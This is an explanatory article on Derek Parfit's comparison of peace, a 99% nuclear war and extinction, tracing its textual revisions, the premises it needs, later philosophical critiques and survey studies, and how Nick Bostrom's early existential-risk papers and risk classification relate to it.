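# How Bostrom, Ord and MacAskill quoted and extended Parfit's passage on human extinction

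## What did Parfit write about peace, near-total death and extinction?

An existential risk is a risk of an event that would end humanity or permanently destroy most of what its future could have been. Philosophers who write about such events often start from about a page near the end of Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He held that the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war. Three younger philosophers who worked at Oxford extended the comparison: Nick Bostrom, whose papers gave existential risk its usual definition, Toby Ord in *The Precipice* (2020) and William MacAskill in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). The argument about extinction became one about any permanent loss of humanity's potential, meaning the good futures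 still open to it, and then one about misaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend.

Parfit (1942–2017) was a British moral philosopher. Chappell, in *Parfit's Ethics*, identifies *Reasons and Persons* and the much later *On What Matters* as his two most significant works. The London Review of Books gives the publication date of *Reasons and Persons* as April 1984. Dancy (2020), in *Derek Parfit*, a memoir for the British Academy, writes that after the book appeared, Parfit was among the three or four most respected moral philosophers of his time. The book has four parts, on moral theories that defeat their own aims, rationality and time, personal identity, and future generations. The extinction passage is in the last section, 154, on pages 453 and 454.

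### The comparison

Parfit begins by saying he believes that if we destroy mankind, "as we now could", the outcome "would be much worse than most people think". Readers in the early 1980s knew that "as we now could" referred to nuclear weapons. Schell (1982), in *The Fate of the Earth*, put the world's stock at some fifty thousand nuclear warheads, with a combined yield about 1.6 million times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

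Parfit compares three outcomes: (1) peace, (2) a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people then alive, and (3) a nuclear war that kills all of them. He takes it as given that (2) is worse than (1) and that (3) is worse than (2), and asks which difference is greater. Most people, he writes, believe it is the difference between peace and 99% death. He believes that the difference between 99% and 100% is "very much greater".

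The majority would be right if only the number of deaths mattered. The world had about 4.8 billion people in 1984, so the first step would kill about 4.75 billion and the second about 48 million more. Parfit cites no survey for his claim about what most people believe, and he does not explain why they would believe it. Warren (2019), writing for the British Psychological Society, gives the obvious reason that going from ordinary life to almost total annihilation is a very big step.

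Opinion among philosophers may lean the other way. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts 2025) reports the moral philosopher Jeff McMahan's remark that most theorists, himself included, regard extinction as "the worst of all practically possible events", though Roberts has serious worries about that intuition. McMahan's remark is weaker than Parfit's ranking, because someone can consider extinction the worst outcome and still think that the difference between peace and 99% death is greater than the difference between 99% death and extinction.

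Parfit supports his ranking only by comparing civilisation's past with its possible future. Civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. If (3) happens, those few thousand years will be the whole of civilised history, but if (2) happens, they may be only a tiny fraction of it. He compares this possible history to a day of which only a fraction of a second has passed.

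Parfit's arithmetic is correct. A day has 86,400 seconds, so if the day represents a billion years, each second represents about 11,600 years. Five thousand years of civilisation then take up 0.43 seconds, and ten thousand years take up 0.86. If he had counted from the origin of the human species, roughly 300,000 years ago, about 26 seconds would have passed. His point hardly depends on the billion-year figure. If civilisation lasted only a million years, the first five thousand would take up about seven minutes of the day, and nearly all of its history would still lie ahead.

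Such long stretches of time matter only if later lives matter as much as earlier ones. About a hundred pages earlier, Parfit had argued that they do, against economists who discount future effects at a fixed yearly rate. He pointed out that at 5% a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. He thought this was indefensible because distance in time has in itself "no more significance than remoteness in space".

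Parfit also limited the comparison to life on Earth, including the billion years he gave for humanity's possible future. Nineteen pages earlier, for a different puzzle, he had imagined people whose ancestors came from Earth living on the planets of other solar systems.

### The two groups who would agree

Parfit supports his ranking by pointing to two groups of people who disagree about what has value but would both accept the ranking because of the same fact about time. He does not derive it from a moral theory of his own.

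One of the groups is classical utilitarians, who think the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of happiness minus misery. For them, extinction is bad because of all the happiness there might have been in the lost years. They would claim, as Parfit says Sidgwick did, that destroying mankind would be "by far the greatest of all conceivable crimes". Henry Sidgwick was a Victorian philosopher whose main work was in many ways the culmination of the classical utilitarian tradition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* (2004).

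Parfit gives no page reference for the remark. The matching sentence, in Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics* (1907), comes from a discussion of a different question, whether an act can be right for one person even though it would do great harm if everybody did it. Sidgwick's example was celibacy. He wrote that if the whole species refused to have children, that would be the "greatest of conceivable crimes" from a utilitarian point of view. It is still commonly thought acceptable for individuals to stay single, because nobody fears that the population will become too small.

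Parfit replaced Sidgwick's refusal to have children with destruction, and added "by far". He also dropped Sidgwick's condition, which tied the remark to the common belief that human happiness is superior to that of other animals. A second condition appears ninety pages earlier in Sidgwick's book, where he counts the preservation of life as good only because human life contains, on average, more happiness than pain. If all life were as undesirable as parts of it had been in his own experience, he would judge any tendency to preserve it "unmitigatedly bad".

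For a utilitarian, changing the example from childlessness to killing doesn't weaken the argument. Killing everyone eliminates the same future as universal childlessness, and also ends the lives of everyone now alive. But Sidgwick's example of universal childlessness is more revealing because nobody in it is killed, so the crime consists entirely in there being no later people. A reader who sees no crime in that has found exactly where he or she disagrees with utilitarians.

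The other group sees little value in the mere sum of happiness. They value the "ideal goods", which Parfit lists as the sciences, the arts and moral progress, meaning progress towards a wholly just world community. On their view, extinction would be extremely bad because the highest achievements of these kinds matter most and would come in future centuries. This argument needs a much shorter future than the utilitarian one, since the best work might come within a few centuries. If the best work were already done, another billion years would add little.

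Parfit also takes the phrase "ideal goods" from Sidgwick and gives it a new use. Sidgwick meant the knowledge of truth, the contemplation of beauty, and free or virtuous action, which are all relations between an individual mind and something outside it. Parfit applies the phrase to the achievements of a civilisation. Sidgwick introduced it to describe a view that he went on to reject. He thought that, on cool reflection, we can justify the importance we attach to such goods only by the happiness they bring to sentient beings. Parfit uses the phrase to label his second group, none of whom he names, although Sidgwick himself belonged to the first.

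It is some evidence for the ranking that people with such different values would agree on it. But these two groups don't represent every view. For example, someone might think the best outcome is the one in which lives go best on average. Apart from the harm to those who die early, this person would regret an early end to history only if later lives would have been better than the average so far. Parfit had discussed several such positions in the preceding chapters, and the result of that discussion explains why he argued from other people's views.

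### Theory X

In Part Four of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit looks for a principle about how to value future lives. He starts from what he calls the Non-Identity Problem. Suppose a community uses up its natural resources. Life is slightly better for three centuries, then much worse for many centuries than it would have been if the community had conserved its resources. The choice of policy also affects who marries whom and when they conceive, so after a few centuries nobody alive would have existed under the other policy. If these people have lives worth living, the choice was not worse for any of them. Parfit, like most people who consider the case, thinks there is still a moral reason against using up the resources.

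The case tells against a *person-affecting view*, on which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist. Parfit discusses a version by the philosopher Jan Narveson, who held that it is good to make people happy but morally neutral to make happy people. Applied to the three outcomes, such a view counts the deaths in (3) and gives no weight to the later generations, since people who never exist have lost nothing. (Parfit also framed "wide" versions, on which causing people to exist can benefit them, and the version that adds up these benefits can count the loss.)

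The main rival is the *total view*, on which an outcome is better the greater the sum of well-being in it, so adding happy lives makes it better. This view leads almost directly to Parfit's ranking, but also to what he named the Repugnant Conclusion. For any population of ten billion people or more, all with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better on the total view, even though its members have lives barely worth living, because enough small amounts of well-being add up to more than any given large amount. Parfit found this "very hard to accept" and thought it gave strong grounds for resisting the total view, though Parfit (2016) noted that several people had reluctantly accepted the conclusion.

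Parfit used the name "Theory X" for a principle that would solve the Non-Identity Problem, avoid the Repugnant Conclusion and pass two further tests. He did not find it. He opens the concluding chapter with a story about Sidgwick, who said of his own book that its first word was *Ethics* and its last *failure*. Parfit writes that *failure* could also have been the last word of Part Four. He thought that others could find Theory X if they tried, but that until someone did, its absence undermined our beliefs about our obligations to future generations. He wrote this on page 451, and the extinction comparison begins on page 453.

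The passage's position in the book affects how far it can be relied on. Parfit had no theory from which to derive the ranking, and he presents it as a belief, introducing both the opening claim and the verdict with "I believe". He could have derived it from the total view, but he had spent much of Part Four resisting that view. The lovers of ideal goods gave him another way to support the ranking, without relying on the Repugnant Conclusion. He never says whether he counts himself in either group.

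An example from about a dozen pages earlier shows how cautious Parfit was about the value of extra lives. He imagines that the Sun grows hotter and that people survive by digging caves, where their descendants live for many thousands of years in poor conditions, though their lives are still worth living. He argues that these added generations do not make the history worse, but he does not say that they make it better. He judges this history better than a shorter one because of the higher quality of life that people enjoy before they move underground.

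The comparison also appears in a section on a different subject, titled "How Both Human History, and the History of Ethics, May Be Just Beginning". Parfit starts the section by denying that everything in ethics has already been said. He argues that, until recently, hardly any atheists made ethics their life's work. The exceptions he mentions are a few ancient Greeks and Romans, Hume, Sidgwick, and possibly Buddha and Confucius. After Sidgwick, most professional moral philosophers who did not believe in God studied the meaning of moral language instead of asking which acts are right. Many people have worked systematically on non-religious ethics only since about 1960.

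Parfit then presents the three outcomes, with no transition. After discussing the two groups, he returns to non-religious ethics, which he says is the least advanced of all the arts and sciences and so could progress the most. Since we cannot know how it will develop, he writes in the last words of the main text, "it is not irrational to have high hopes". In this context, the long future is mainly a reason for hope about moral philosophy, and extinction would end that progress. The abstract of Parfit's book presents his conclusion as being that the subject is young and promising, and does not mention extinction.

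### Two printings

Quotations of the passage differ in their first sentence because Parfit revised it. Oxford University Press issued a corrected paperback in 1986 and reprinted it with further corrections in 1987. In a note added in 1987, Parfit mentions "several stylistic corrections or revisions" without listing them, and the changes to section 154 fit that description.

| Subject of the phrase | First printing, 1984 | Corrected printing, 1986–87 |
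|---|---|---|
| Our power to destroy mankind | "as we now could" | "as we now can" |
| The result | "would be much worse" | "will be much worse" |
| Who shares the ranking | "My view is the view of" two groups | "My view is held by" two groups |
| The classical utilitarians | "who would accept my view" | "who hold my view" |
| Open disbelief in God | "a very recent event" | "a recent event" |
| Systematic non-religious ethics | "only since about 1960" | "only since the 1960s" |

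The new verbs make the destruction of mankind sound less like a supposition and more like something that might happen. The argument is unchanged, including its three outcomes, their ranking and the billion years. The corrected printing still carries the copyright date 1984, so writers who quote from it cite the 1984 book. Philosophy Now's *What's The Worst That Could Happen*, for example, gives the 1984 date and page numbers above the later wording. The blog Overcoming Bias also has the later wording, but with "these thousand years" in place of "these few thousand years". Bostrom made his own cuts when he quoted the passage in 2013.

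### Hedges and silences

In both printings, Parfit writes cautiously that the past few thousand years "may be" only a tiny fraction of civilised history, and that the difference between (2) and (3) "may thus be" the difference between that fraction and the rest. He compares a "possible history" to a day. But he concludes, without a "may", that the second difference *is* very much greater. To get from a future that may be long to a loss that is greater, a reader has to add an assumption, most naturally a probability that the survivors of (2) would go on to have that long history. Parfit gives no such probability, and he does not discuss whether the remaining 1% would rebuild.

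He gives no probability for the war either. He writes "as we now could", which refers to a capacity and not to how likely anyone is to use it. Parfit also doesn't rank the causes of extinction. Nuclear war is the only one he mentions, and it is the cause in both (2) and (3), so the comparison is only about the number of dead, not about which danger deserves the most attention. He gives no advice in the passage. His nearest practical remark comes some seventy pages earlier, where he notes that an answer to how many people there should ever be might "affect our view about nuclear weapons".

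The three outcomes also leave out any world in which humanity survives but things go badly permanently, since (1) is peace and (2) differs from (3) only in that some people survive. Elsewhere in the book, Parfit had described a long history of roughly that kind, which he called the Z-Future. In it, ten billion people are alive at every moment until the Sun ends human history, and their quality of life is always close to the level below which it would be bad for such lives to be lived. He used the Z-Future to test principles about population and did not refer back to it in section 154.

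## What must be true for extinction to be so much worse than 99% death?

In Parfit's comparison, nearly all the deaths occur in the step from peace to the 99% war. The last step, from that war to extinction, can be the worse one only because of what the survivors and their descendants would have gone on to do. His ranking therefore needs four premises:

1. The surviving 1% would rebuild civilisation.
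2. Civilisation would then last for a very long time.
3. Its future would be good on balance.
4. The absence of that future would be a loss, even though the people who would have lived in it never exist to miss it.

Parfit states only the premise about the future's length. He hints at recovery with "may be", and he does not claim in the passage that the future would be good. He leaves the last premise to the utilitarians and those who value ideal goods, who both count a missing future as a loss.

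### How likely recovery must be

Suppose that 8 billion people are alive now and that a quadrillion (10¹⁵) more would live if civilisation continued. *Would extinction be so bad?* (Crisp, 2021) attributes the quadrillion estimate to Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who call it conservative. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) quotes a conservative figure from Bostrom that is ten times larger.

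Count each lost life as one unit, whether a war cuts it short or it never begins. Assume that peace would certainly lead to the long future, which ignores later catastrophes, and that if the survivors of the 99% war fail to recover, they are the last generation. If p is the chance that they recover, the expected losses (losses weighted by their probability) are:

- from peace to the 99% war: 7.92 billion + (1 − p) × 10¹⁵ lives
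- from the 99% war to extinction: 80 million + p × 10¹⁵ lives

| Chance of recovery | Loss from peace to 99% death | Loss from 99% death to extinction | Last step as a multiple of the step to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.92 billion | 1,000 trillion | about 126,000 |
| 99% | 10 trillion | 990 trillion | about 99 |
| 90% | 100 trillion | 900 trillion | about 9 |
| 75% | 250 trillion | 750 trillion | about 3 |
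| 50% | 500 trillion | 500 trillion | just under 1 |
| 10% | 900 trillion | 100 trillion | about 1/9 |
| 0% | 1,000 trillion | 80 million | about 1/12,500,000 |

The ratio falls sharply if recovery is less than certain. A 1% chance that the survivors fail to recover means an expected loss of 10 trillion lives, more than a thousand times the 7.92 billion deaths, and this loss counts as part of the harm of the 99% war. The ratio is then almost exactly the odds of recovery, p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the chance of recovery, and the size of the future hardly matters. At a 90% chance of recovery, the ratio is about 9, even with Bostrom's larger figure. The ranking reverses when the chance falls below about 50.0004%. So on these assumptions, "very much greater" is right only if the 80 million survivors would very probably rebuild.

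A low chance of recovery doesn't make extinction any less bad, but it makes the 99% war nearly as bad as extinction, because that war would probably end civilisation too. A pessimist about recovery would therefore agree with the majority that the step from peace to the 99% war is the greater one, though for a reason that has little to do with the number of deaths.

The ranking can hold even if a life that never begins counts for much less than a death, as may seem right. Suppose an unborn life counts for a thousandth of a death. If recovery is certain, the step from 99% death to extinction is still about 126 times as great as the step to 99%, and if recovery is 90% likely, it is about 8 times as great. With certain recovery, the two steps are equal only when an unborn life counts for about eight millionths of a death. If unborn lives count for nothing, only the deaths matter, and the step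 to 99% is 99 times as great as the last one.

### Whether the future would be good

Crisp, a moral philosopher at Oxford, doubts that the world's continued existence would be good on balance. He uses a test proposed by the Harvard philosopher C. I. Lewis, which is to judge an outcome by imagining going through all the experiences in it. If God offered Crisp every pain and pleasure that would ever occur without extinction, he would not be eager to accept. He then asks readers to choose between non-existence and an hour of torture by electric shock followed by a period of pleasure. He thinks it is not unreasonable to believe that no amount of good could make up for that hour. He also suggests that we underrate extreme agony, which is hard even for victims to remember and which they say they cannot convey.

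If Crisp's suggestion about torture is right, Parfit's ranking should be reversed. A peaceful world contains torture too, so extinction would be the best of the three outcomes. The best reason to resist the suggestion is that it implies a single hour of torture would outweigh all the happiness in any history. A more modest objection, which is harder to answer, is that nobody knows how much agony the next quadrillion lives would contain. Parfit gives no estimate in the passage. Crisp concludes only that extinction might be good and that the question deserves more attention.

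Even someone who accepts the total view and expects human lives to be happy has to consider other animals. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that humans displace wild animals. Populations of land vertebrates fell by an average of 28% in about forty years. If those animals have lives barely worth living, their absence is a loss on the total view, and enough of them could outweigh a large and happy human population, the same kind of trade as in the Repugnant Conclusion. If their lives are worse than nothing, displacing them counts in humanity's favour.

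Farm animals raise a different worry, because people bring them into existence. American farms produced nearly 9 billion broiler chickens in 2007. Mogensen describes a version of the total view that could answer both worries by giving higher goods, such as art and understanding, absolute priority over lower pleasures and pains. Then no number of chickens with slightly bad lives could outweigh the best human lives. But this answer works only if the chickens' lives are just slightly bad, and some writers Mogensen cites think those lives are wretched.

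People who value the ideal goods must also decide how to combine the value of separate achievements. Mogensen reads Parfit's remark about the highest achievements as judging a history by its best achievement alone. By that standard a longer history can never be worse, because adding years cannot lower a maximum. Adding years can lower an average, however, and the philosopher Thomas Hurka has argued that averaging is more plausible for excellence than adding up. Mogensen gives the example of Francis Ford Coppola, whose career as a filmmaker might have been a greater achievement if he had retired in 1980, after *The Godfather* and *Apocalypse Now*. If the same is true of humanity, a billion comfortable years of lesser work would make its history worse.

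### Whether a missing future is a loss

Even if the future is certain to be good, it supports Parfit's ranking only if its absence matters morally. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) reply to the philosophers Elizabeth Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick, who deny that preventing many worthwhile lives is what makes causing extinction wrong.

McMahan wrote *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* in the spring of 1983, with comments from Parfit. The paper gives three explanations of why extinction seems so bad. One is that living people's activities would lose much of their meaning if they expected to be the last generation. This gives little support to Parfit's ranking, because a war that kills everyone quickly leaves nobody to feel that loss. Another explanation is that the continuing development of culture has value in its own right, which is close to the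 view of those who value the ideal goods.

McMahan put most weight on the explanation that existence can be a benefit. Nearly everyone agrees that it would be wrong to create a person whose life would be worse than no life at all, and McMahan thought the best explanation was that doing so would harm that person. But if creating someone with a miserable life can harm them, creating someone with a happy life can benefit them. If there is also a moral reason to benefit people, there is a moral reason to create happy people, and extinction would prevent an enormous number of them from receiving that benefit.

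The natural objection is that when a happy person never exists, nobody is worse off. McMahan replied with a version of Parfit's case about resources, in which it seems wrong for a community to use up its resources although doing so is worse for nobody. This is a good argument that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone. But in this case there are later people whichever policy the community chooses, and someone could think it matters how well off future people are without thinking it matters whether there are any.

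McMahan also saw that the benefit of existence could not fully explain why extinction is so bad. Suppose that settling a second planet would double the number of future people. Failing to settle it would deny life to about as many people as extinction on Earth would, yet extinction seems far worse. He attributed the difference to the loss of meaning and the end of culture. If he was right, much of the badness of extinction does not depend on the number of missing lives.

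McMahan returned to the problem in a 2024 paper, which Roberts examines. The paper uses a case from the philosopher Jonathan Glover, in which everyone takes a pill that makes their own lives as good as possible but also makes them infertile. McMahan thinks the result is worse than survival. Since the pill makes no living person worse off, the explanation must refer to the people who could have had good lives. He holds that merely possible people matter for their own sakes, whether or not they come to exist, and that a happy existence benefits the person who has it.

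Roberts accepts all this but argues that the conclusion also requires a further claim, that the benefit someone misses by never existing counts against the outcome in which they never exist. Roberts suggests that a person's loss can make an outcome worse only if the person exists in that outcome. On this view, a miserable child's suffering counts against creating the child, but the happiness a child misses by never existing does not make the outcome worse. This fits the common belief that people do not have to have children, but must treat them well if they do.

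McMahan objects to views of this kind by imagining that we could populate a distant planet with a vast number of people, most of them happy and a small proportion miserable. If only the misery counts, it seems we must leave the planet empty. Roberts replies that populating it is permissible, because each possible settler has a good chance of a good life, and a parent may take a similar gamble for a child who already exists. But Roberts still ranks the populated planet below the empty one. This ranking seems to imply that, apart from the effects on people who already exist, extinction would be better than a long future after a war if some later people would be miserable.

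McMahan could also use the case about resources against Roberts, who proposes that one outcome is worse than another only if someone who exists in the worse outcome would be better off in some available outcome. If the only two options are depleting resources and conserving them, nobody in the depleted future would be better off if resources were conserved, so Roberts's proposal implies that depletion is not worse. Roberts could answer that real choices usually include another outcome in which the same people fare better. That is a fair reply about real policies, but it avoids the implication only by adding options to the case.

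According to Roberts, McMahan ends his paper with a dilemma. Either the reason to create happy people is weak, and avoiding extinction matters less than many people believe, or it is strong, and people have a duty to have children far more often than most would accept. The example with a quadrillion lives offers a way out, because if recovery were certain, a reason only eight millionths as strong as the reason to prevent a death would make the two steps equally bad. But this works only if weak reasons add up across people. Roberts doubts that they do, giving the example that bringing twenty happy kittens into existence does not seem to make up for leaving one kitten to suffer.

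Some philosophers hope to avoid the dispute by finding a value in humanity's survival that does not depend on new happy lives. Mogensen discusses Frick's proposal that humanity is valuable in itself because of its intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities, so we should want to preserve it. This would explain why people want humanity to continue without wanting the largest possible population. It also supports Parfit's last step without assuming a billion-year future, because killing the last 1% destroys humanity itself.

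Mogensen's main objection is that neutrality about new lives can cancel other values. Suppose one person exists, with a welfare level of 5. An outcome in which that person has 6 and a second person exists with 1 seems better, since the first person gains and the added life is neutral. But an outcome in which both people have 5 would be better than that one, because its total is higher and it is perfectly equal. It differs from the original only by an extra life worth living, so someone neutral about extra lives cannot call it better than the original. The outcome with 6 and 1 is worse than the equal one, so it can't be better than the original either. In the same way, billions of supposedly neutral lives might cancel the value of preserving humanity.

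By the same reasoning, happy lives can cancel out bad things even if adding those lives is neutral. Neutrality about happy lives therefore does not imply that extinction would be an improvement, even if some future lives are miserable. Mogensen uses this point against David Benatar, who argues that existing is always a net harm because its pains make it worse than never existing, while its pleasures do not make it better. Benatar assumes that something bad plus something neutral must be bad overall.

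Mogensen also doubts that humanity deserves to be preserved for its own sake. The philosopher Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust the end of humankind would no longer be a special tragedy. People who want to preserve valuable things as they are should also mourn the species humans have wiped out. Perhaps Frick's best answer is that a thing can have done great wrong and still be worth preserving, but this gives no way to compare its loss with billions of deaths.

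James Lenman (2002) argues in *On becoming extinct* that, from an impersonal point of view, it does not matter when humanity disappears, although it is reasonable for particular people to want successors. Humanity will end eventually in any case, so Parfit's last step brings that end forward. Trisel (2004), in *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts*, finds the impersonal part of Lenman's argument convincing. If Lenman is right, the last step consists of about 80 million deaths and the frustration of people's hopes for successors.

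An adherent of the total view would answer that a later end allows more happy lives. Owen Clifton objects, in an abstract on a Queen's University page, that a dystopia could contain more net happiness than a utopia, yet losing it would not matter terribly. *Unfinished Business* (Knutzen 2023) discusses what may be a better answer to Lenman, which is that extinction any time soon would be regrettable because humanity still has important work to do. This makes the date matter without assigning value to each extra life. But once the work is done, which might take much less than a billion years, this idea gives no further reason to continue.

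### What the public thinks

Parfit predicted that most people would disagree with him, and Schubert and colleagues tested the prediction 35 years later. In a preliminary study of 183 Americans, 78% said that human extinction would be bad. The better people expected the future to be, the worse they judged extinction (a correlation of 0.51). That judgment correlated more weakly (0.22) with the belief that an extra happy person makes the world better. The average answer on that question was close to neutral, at 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7.

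The main experiments used samples of 1,251 British adults, 855 American adults and 196 Oxford students. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The researchers lowered Parfit's 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. They also replaced his "peace" with no catastrophe, because "peace" has positive associations, and did not specify the cause of the catastrophe.

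Each participant saw one of several versions. The zebra version applied the same percentages to zebras. The sterility version had people lose the ability to have children instead of dying. Another version reminded participants to consider long-term consequences and said that humanity could have a long future if it survived. The utopia version said that humanity would recover and live for a very long time in a world better than today's in every conceivable way. The researchers also recruited 71 people who regarded reducing existential risk as the most important cause. They found them through social media groups and a newsletter on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

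| Version | British adults | American adults | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% (50 of 213) | 19% (27 of 144) | 37% (24 of 65) | 86% (24 of 28) |
| Zebras | 44% (98 of 221) | 35% (55 of 159) | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% (97 of 208) | 29% (44 of 153) | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% (97 of 193) | 39% (58 of 147) | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% (165 of 215) | 67% (105 of 157) | 77% (63 of 82) | 95% (35 of 37) |

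*Share who judged the difference between 80% death and extinction to be the greater, among those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order.*

Parfit's prediction was right, even though the change from 99% to 80% favoured his own view. The change made recovery easier to imagine and narrowed the gap in deaths. The step from peace to 80% death killed four times as many people as the step from there to extinction, instead of 99 times as many. The percentages leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes in another order, including about a third of the Oxford students who saw the basic version. Counting everyone who saw that version, 19% of the British sample, 16% of the Americans and 24% of the students agreed with Parfit.

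In the utopia version, the survivors recover and their descendants have a long, good future, so it comes close to testing only whether people count a missing future as a loss. Most participants sided with Parfit in this version, which suggests that many of those who disagree with him in the basic version either aren't thinking about the future or don't assume it will be good. Still, about a quarter of the British participants and a third of the Americans thought the deaths of the first 80% mattered more, even in the utopia version.

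Nobody dies in the sterility version, which resembles Sidgwick's case of a species that stops having children. Most participants still thought the step to 80% was greater. In the American sample, the difference from the basic version fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059).

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long term. They also find that participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were somewhat more likely to agree with Parfit, and suggest that more careful thought might lead more people to his view. The evidence for that is thin. A reminder to consider the long term can hint at the answer the researchers want, and the utopia version describes the lost future in glowing terms. People who work on existential risk may well have already encountered Parfit's argument, so their agreement is weak evidence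 that reflection leads people to his view.

The American and Oxford studies were replications by the same team, and no independent team appears to have repeated the three-outcome question by 2026. In the closest later work, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed Americans and Chinese people about extinction on its own. Between 66% and 70% of each sample called it bad, 7% to 9% called it good, and 21% to 27% said it was neither. Americans gave the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who die as the strongest reasons why it would be bad. When another American sample ranked eight goals for society, reducing the risk of extinction came sixth, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

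## Did Bostrom's first papers on existential risk start from Parfit?

Bostrom never mentions Parfit in his first two papers on existential risk. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he defined the term and listed 104 references, none to Parfit. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued that utilitarians should make reducing existential risk their chief goal. Apart from Bostrom's own work, that paper cites only one moral philosopher, Richard Brandt, along with an astrophysicist and several writers on future technology.

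The philosophical book Bostrom uses most in 2002 is John Leslie's *The end of the world* (1996). He cites it in six places, calls it excellent, refers readers to its fourth chapter for the ethics of human extinction, and thanks Leslie for comments.

A missing citation doesn't prove that Bostrom had not read Parfit. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom discusses "person-affecting" utilitarianism, a term Parfit had used, and observes in a footnote that different actions lead different sperm to fertilise different eggs, so our choices leave hardly any future person better or worse off. This is the fact behind Parfit's Non-Identity Problem. But philosophers had been discussing that problem for two decades, and Bostrom thanks John Broome, Crisp and Lenman, among others, in the paper, so he could have learned of it in many ways. Neither the term nor the footnote concerns Parfit's three outcomes. Bostrom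 doesn't say in either paper where he got the idea of existential risk.

### What Leslie had argued

Leslie was a philosopher at the University of Guelph in Canada. In an article about his book, *The end is nigh* (1996), he lists dangers that include nuclear and biological war, the loss of the ozone layer, runaway greenhouse warming, accidents in high-energy physics and tiny self-replicating machines. He first put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5%, then raised it to 40% because of the *doomsday argument*, which he credits to the cosmologist Brandon Carter. (In the book he was a little more hopeful. The review *Apocalypse sooner or later*, in Times Higher Education, quotes him as putting the chance of survival at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent".)

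The doomsday argument starts from the fact that roughly one in ten of all humans ever born are alive now. If humanity dies out soon, our place in human history is fairly ordinary. If humanity fills the galaxy, perhaps fewer than one in ten million humans will have lived when we did. Leslie thinks we should be reluctant to believe we are so exceptional, and should therefore raise our estimate of the risk of early extinction.

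The review *Apocalypse Not Just Now*, in the London Review of Books, explains the reasoning that made Leslie so pessimistic with an urn that contains either 10 or 100 numbered balls. If both are equally likely and someone draws ball 3 at random, the chance that the urn holds only 10 balls rises from 50% to 91%. The reviewer objects that this works only for a random draw, and nobody drew us at random from all the humans who will ever live. Bostrom also rejects the argument as applied to our actual situation, though he drew on Leslie's survey of dangers.

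Leslie also attacked philosophers who think that extinction would be no tragedy because people who never exist cannot have a right to be born. He counted such doctrines among the threats to our survival, "assuming that anyone listened to philosophers". Tännsjö (1997), in *Doom soon?*, sympathised with the main argument of Leslie's book but complained that he had neglected the Repugnant Conclusion. The same complaint could be made about Bostrom's 2003 paper, where he assumes the total view for most of the argument and never mentions the Repugnant Conclusion, which led Parfit to resist that view.

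### The grid and the definition

Bostrom starts the 2002 paper by classifying risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). This gives six kinds of risk, and he calls the global, terminal kind existential. He adds probability as a third dimension.

Bostrom calls a risk terminal if it would kill its victims or cripple them irreversibly, leaving them far less chance of living the sort of life they aspire to. A life sentence in prison or permanent severe brain damage is terminal for one person, and permanent enslavement is terminal for a people. By analogy, humanity could suffer a terminal disaster and survive. Bostrom accordingly defines an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He published this definition eleven years before the 2013 paper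 in which he quotes Parfit's passage, so he did not derive it by extending that quotation.

The grid separates disasters by whether humanity could recover, while Parfit's comparison separates them by how many people die. A war that kills everyone is existential, and so is one that kills 99% of people if the survivors never rebuild. If they do rebuild, the war is endurable. Bostrom, unlike Parfit, considers whether they would rebuild, and is unsure. He notes that we may have used up too much of the easily available coal, oil and minerals for a primitive society to regain our level of technology, although surviving records of our knowledge could make it easier.

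He then divides existential risks into four classes, with names that partly echo T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending not with a bang but a whimper.

| Class | What happens | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | Misuse of self-replicating nanotechnology, nuclear war, an engineered virus, an asteroid |
| Crunch | Human life continues but can never develop into "posthumanity" | Collapse without recovery, a world government that stops technological progress |
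| Shriek | Some form of posthumanity arises, but it is a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable | A permanent and intolerant world regime, rule by a single enhanced mind |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation slowly and irrevocably loses nearly everything we value | Evolution that favours efficient competitors over those who spend resources on play or art |

Bostrom also lists badly programmed artificial intelligence under both bangs and shrieks. He thinks a crunch is much less likely than a bang, and gives shrieks a substantial probability. He considers it misguided to put the overall chance of an existential disaster below 25%. He calls this a subjective opinion, and does not calculate it from the separate risks.

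Parfit's three outcomes include only bangs and, if the survivors of the 99% war fail to rebuild, crunches. Shrieks and whimpers are hard to identify because doing so requires a judgment about what is desirable, as Bostrom admits in the case of shrieks. He gives the example of people who think a good future must include as many as possible of those now alive. For them, even a smooth transition to posthumanity would be an existential disaster if it took eighty years, since almost everyone alive today would be dead by then. He declines to say whether they are right.

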